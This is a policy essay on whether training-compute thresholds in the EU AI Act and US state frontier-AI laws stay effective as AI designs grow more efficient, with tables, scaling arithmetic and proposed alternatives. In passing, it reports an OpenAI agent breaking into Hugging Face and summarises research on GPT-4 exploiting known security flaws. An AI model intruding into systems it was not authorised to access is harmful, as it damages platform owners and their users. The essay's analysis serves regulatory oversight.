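| Training compute with today's design | With a design 10 times as efficient | With a design 100 times as efficient |
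|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 (below the threshold) | 5 × 10^24 (below) | 5 × 10^23 (below) |
| 5 × 10^26 (above) | 5 × 10^25 (below) | 5 × 10^24 (below) |
| 5 × 10^27 (above) | 5 × 10^26 (above) | 5 × 10^25 (below) |
| 5 × 10^28 (above) | 5 × 10^27 (above) | 5 × 10^26 (above) |

After the tenfold gain, a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would no longer cover abilities that take between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP today. After the hundredfold gain, it would also miss abilities that take up to 10^28. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 at present, so a hundredfold gain could put the abilities of most or all of them below the threshold. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25, so after a tenfold gain it would still cover the abilities that the American laws cover now.

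No single threshold works well for two designs whose efficiency differs by a factor of 100. To cover the same abilities in the more efficient one, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25 or 10^24, but the lower number would also apply to the many models still using the old design. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A threshold of 10^24 would cover DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4 and Meta's largest Llama 3 model, although all three are far from the current frontier.

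The example leaves out how developers would respond. A company with enough compute for a 10^27 FLOP training run would probably use the new design to train a more capable model with the same compute, rather than the same model with less, so the law would still cover it. The models that fall below the threshold would come mainly from companies with less compute. Many of those companies also have revenue under $500 million, so lowering the American thresholds would subject them only to the lighter set of duties.

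### Slow improvement and sudden change

If methods become *g* times as efficient each year and lawmakers revise the threshold every *t* years, the threshold is too high by a factor of up to *g*^*t* just before each revision. With revisions every two years, it would be about 2.5 times too high at the 1.57-fold yearly rate from experiments with public training recipes. It would be nine times too high at a threefold rate, and a hundred times too high at a tenfold rate, Ho's best guess for progress of every kind.

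Officials can keep a compute threshold up to date with gradual progress only if that progress is fairly slow or they revise the threshold fairly quickly. If Ho is right, two years of ordinary progress would weaken a threshold as much as a breakthrough would.

A sudden design change is worse mainly because nobody can plan for it. Suppose a developer in California found a hundredfold improvement in February 2027, a month after the state's first recommendations are due. The next set would be due by January 2028, and a bill passed that year would normally take effect in January 2029, almost two years after the discovery. The Legislature could act sooner, but only if its members knew about the discovery and agreed on what it meant.

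The Commission could respond faster by designating the new model individually, without changing the threshold. Its scientific panel can alert it to such models. The Commission would still need evidence that the model was unusually capable, which may not exist before release.

The last big change of architecture, from the LSTM to the transformer, was less abrupt than this. The transformer was only about seven times as efficient in the smallest comparisons, and its estimated advantage reached the hundreds only at the scale of models trained years later. A regulator in 2018 would have had time to react. Regulators would get no such warning of the design Byrnes expects, because he thinks it would be far more efficient even in a small model. No one has built it, so a threshold law should probably not be designed around it, but the law should have some way of dealing with a model that arrives without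 warning.

### Compute as a first filter

The fullest defence of thresholds comes from Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that training compute is a crude measure of ability and an even cruder measure of risk. Their claim is that it is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Regulators would use it like this:

1. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold notifies the government.
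2. The developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities and assesses the risks.
3. The results determine which safety measures the model needs.

The reasons for using compute in the first step are mostly practical. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and a company renting out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler calculate that an A100, a widely used AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 of them running for a year. Anyone training on that scale can afford lawyers and safety tests, while small companies and universities fall below the threshold.

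California officials reviewing the definitions must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, and whether outsiders could check. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists these criteria and invited public comments until June 2026. Both criteria favour compute over tests of ability, which nobody can run before the model is trained.

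Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) criticizes compute thresholds. Cohere develops language models, and the paper drew on an essay by Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab. The paper argues that a model's ability also depends on data quality, improvements made after the main training run, and architecture, such as the transformer. It adds that risk depends on how people use a model, and warns that a fixed threshold will direct scrutiny at large models that may be harmless while smaller, more capable ones escape it.

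Some of Cohere's evidence is weaker than it looks. Cohere points out that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 22 times as many parameters. But Falcon took only about five times as much compute to train, because Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Cohere also cites a 2012 Google system that needed 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images, which other researchers did a year later with two cores and four graphics processors. A graphics processor does far more arithmetic than a core, so comparing the number of chips shows little about how many operations the task needs.

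The general point still holds after these corrections. In earlier experiments, newer data alone had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and a compute threshold does not measure data quality.

Heim and Koessler reply that critics misjudge what a threshold is for. If a large model turns out to be harmless, the tests in the second step will show it, and the developer has lost only some time and money. I expect Cohere would accept that much. But the reply does not work for a dangerous model below the threshold, because that model never reaches the later tests. Efficient designs cause this kind of error, which is a reason to set the threshold low or to add another criterion for testing a model.

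Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds to cover only the main training run, because fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the compute. The largest addition they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They noted, however, that later improvements could raise a model's ability as much as using 5 to 20 times more compute in training would. All four laws include compute from later training. Including it now looks like the better choice, because developers have since put much more compute into teaching models to reason. None of the laws counts the compute a model uses when it answers questions.

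### What tests on AI models can tell lawmakers

Some AI systems already have dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But developers rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, so it is hard to relate such incidents to the compute thresholds in the laws.

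GPT-4 is an older case with a usable estimate of its training compute. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could exploit 15 real security flaws when given published descriptions of them. GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws, while GPT-3.5 and several open models, including Llama 2 70B, exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only 7%.

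| Model | Estimated training compute | Flaws exploited | EU threshold | American thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | 0% | Below | Below |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 87% | Above | Below |

The skill appeared between these two amounts of compute, which differ 25-fold. GPT-4 used twice the compute of the EU's threshold but only a fifth of the American laws' threshold. That does not prove the American threshold is too high, because exploiting a flaw that someone has already described is a much lesser capability than causing a billion dollars of damage. The two models also differ in data and methods, so compute may not explain the whole difference in skill.

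Since then the compute needed has fallen. DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth as much training compute as GPT-4, and DeepSeek reported scores close to those of GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor, on many tests. So by the end of 2024, a model could have roughly GPT-4's general ability with training compute well under the EU's threshold. General benchmarks cannot show whether such a model was equally good at hacking.

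The Chinese developer Moonshot has shown that the choice of training data can directly change a dangerous capability. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, and its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Both versions would fall on the same side of a compute threshold, although one is measurably worse at hacking.

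Filtering had only a modest effect. The filtered model still scored far above the previous model's 33%. One likely reason is that much of hacking is ordinary programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove. This is a single score on a single test, reported by the developer, so it does not establish that filtering makes a model safe. But it does show that a law based on compute alone gives developers no credit for trying to make their models safer.

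Tests of AI models whose training compute is known should already replace comparisons with animals as evidence for setting thresholds. They avoid all the conversions needed to get from a raven's brain to a legal threshold. Their results are good enough to set a number when the compute figures are reliable, models of several sizes have taken the same test, and the test resembles the harm that worries lawmakers. The study of GPT-4 partly meets these conditions. We might still learn something from animals about AI designs that nobody has built, but even there the measured gap between the LSTM and the transformer is more relevant.

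The American laws could do more to produce this evidence. They require developers to publish certain information when they release a frontier model, including the languages it supports and, for large developers, the results of risk assessments, but none requires them to publish training compute. If developers had to publish it next to their test results, lawmakers would soon have a much better idea of how much training compute it takes for dangerous abilities to appear.

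### Which way the threshold should move

Better methods are a reason to lower a threshold over time, because they get more ability from each FLOP. Heim and Koessler give two reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless, and as computing gets cheaper, the law covers more small companies.

So far, most of the political pressure has been to raise the thresholds. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. It also reports that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio support revising the threshold and giving companies a way to contest the classification. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, and observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within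 months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A review was reportedly among the Commission's priorities for the year (internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). The American threshold will face the same pressure, since analysts cited by Crowell & Moring expect about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

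People disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall because they disagree about what the laws are for. A threshold meant to watch the newest and least understood models should rise with the frontier. If the aim is to cover every model that could help someone build a weapon, the threshold should fall as methods improve, because that ability is just as dangerous when it takes less compute. California has chosen to focus on the frontier, and its officials must recommend updates that keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The legislature acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need separate legislation.

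Both aims are reasonable, but a single threshold cannot achieve both. The EU could use two thresholds more easily than the states could, because the European Commission can introduce additional thresholds as well as adjust the existing one. Developers could face the full set of duties above a threshold that rises over time, and only have to run a few standard tests above a lower one.

Laws could also count effective compute, which is the compute used multiplied by the method's efficiency. A model trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP with a design ten times as efficient would count as 2 × 10^26 and fall under the American laws. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than plain compute, but much harder to measure. If a company and a regulator measured the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at different model sizes, their estimates could differ by a factor of 50 even if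 both acted in good faith.

### Testing models, or regulating companies

Tests of ability would catch a dangerous model whatever its design. The EU has the legal basis for this, since the Commission can designate a model because of its capabilities, its number of users or the tools it can operate, but the Commission may lack the staff. Stan reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. That might be enough to test a handful of models a year, but not tens of them plus every smaller model that might prove surprisingly capable.

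Illinois's audits will not fill this gap. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its published framework and the law's other requirements, but does not have to test the model independently. The audits also apply only to large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A model may score low on a test because the testers didn't find the right way to use it, and people can later add tools that make it more capable. Testing also happens after the model exists, when someone could already steal it. Tests therefore work better alongside a compute threshold than instead of one. It would be sensible to run cheap automated tests on many models, including those well below today's thresholds, and save more expensive testing for the models that do well.

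The EU's guidelines already use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, and this could serve as a starting point. When a developer distills a larger model into a smaller one, the compute used for the larger model also counts toward the smaller model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This is a good rule because a distilled model gets much of its ability from the larger model's training.

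Lawmakers could also apply rules to the company instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for doing this with the largest developers. Such rules would still cover OpenAI or Google if a new design cut their training compute a hundredfold, but they would not cover a small company that found the design first. The American laws could miss both kinds of company, because their further duties apply only to companies that pass both the compute test and the revenue test. Applying those duties to companies that pass either test would cover more of the dangerous models, but also large companies that build nothing risky.

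Spending is another possible measure. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original RAISE Act required training costs above $100 million as well as 10^26 operations. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would drop compute entirely and cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on one model. But the cost of a training run falls with the compute it needs. A design ten times as efficient would cut the cost of a $100 million model to $10 million, and one a hundred times as efficient would cut it to $1 million. The Michigan bill's $5 million test would catch the first model and miss the second. A developer's total spending would change less, since a company that saves on one model will usually spend the money on another.

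### Limits on research

The most drastic remedy would be to stop people from finding much more efficient designs. None of the four laws does this. One way would be to cap the compute researchers may use for experiments, but that would work only if finding new methods takes a lot of compute.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. Among those that used substantial resources, the requirement doubled every year. But either a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server, could still have allowed half of the 36. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

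The study covers improvements to familiar kinds of models and doesn't measure how much compute it would take to discover a new architecture. It also counts methods that researchers found when only their budgets limited their compute. A cap might have a larger effect than these figures suggest, because researchers under a strict cap could have invented the transformer without learning how well it worked at scale.

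Even so, a cap low enough to stop most of these innovations would apply to university departments and small companies, and officials would have to monitor single servers. Restricting what researchers may publish would raise similar problems and would slow safety work along with other research. Requiring companies to tell regulators about large gains in efficiency would be much less burdensome. Big developers already have to send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and they could report a tenfold saving in training compute in the same document. Regulators would then hear about a new design from the companies most likely to find it, perhaps before anyone had used it at full scale.
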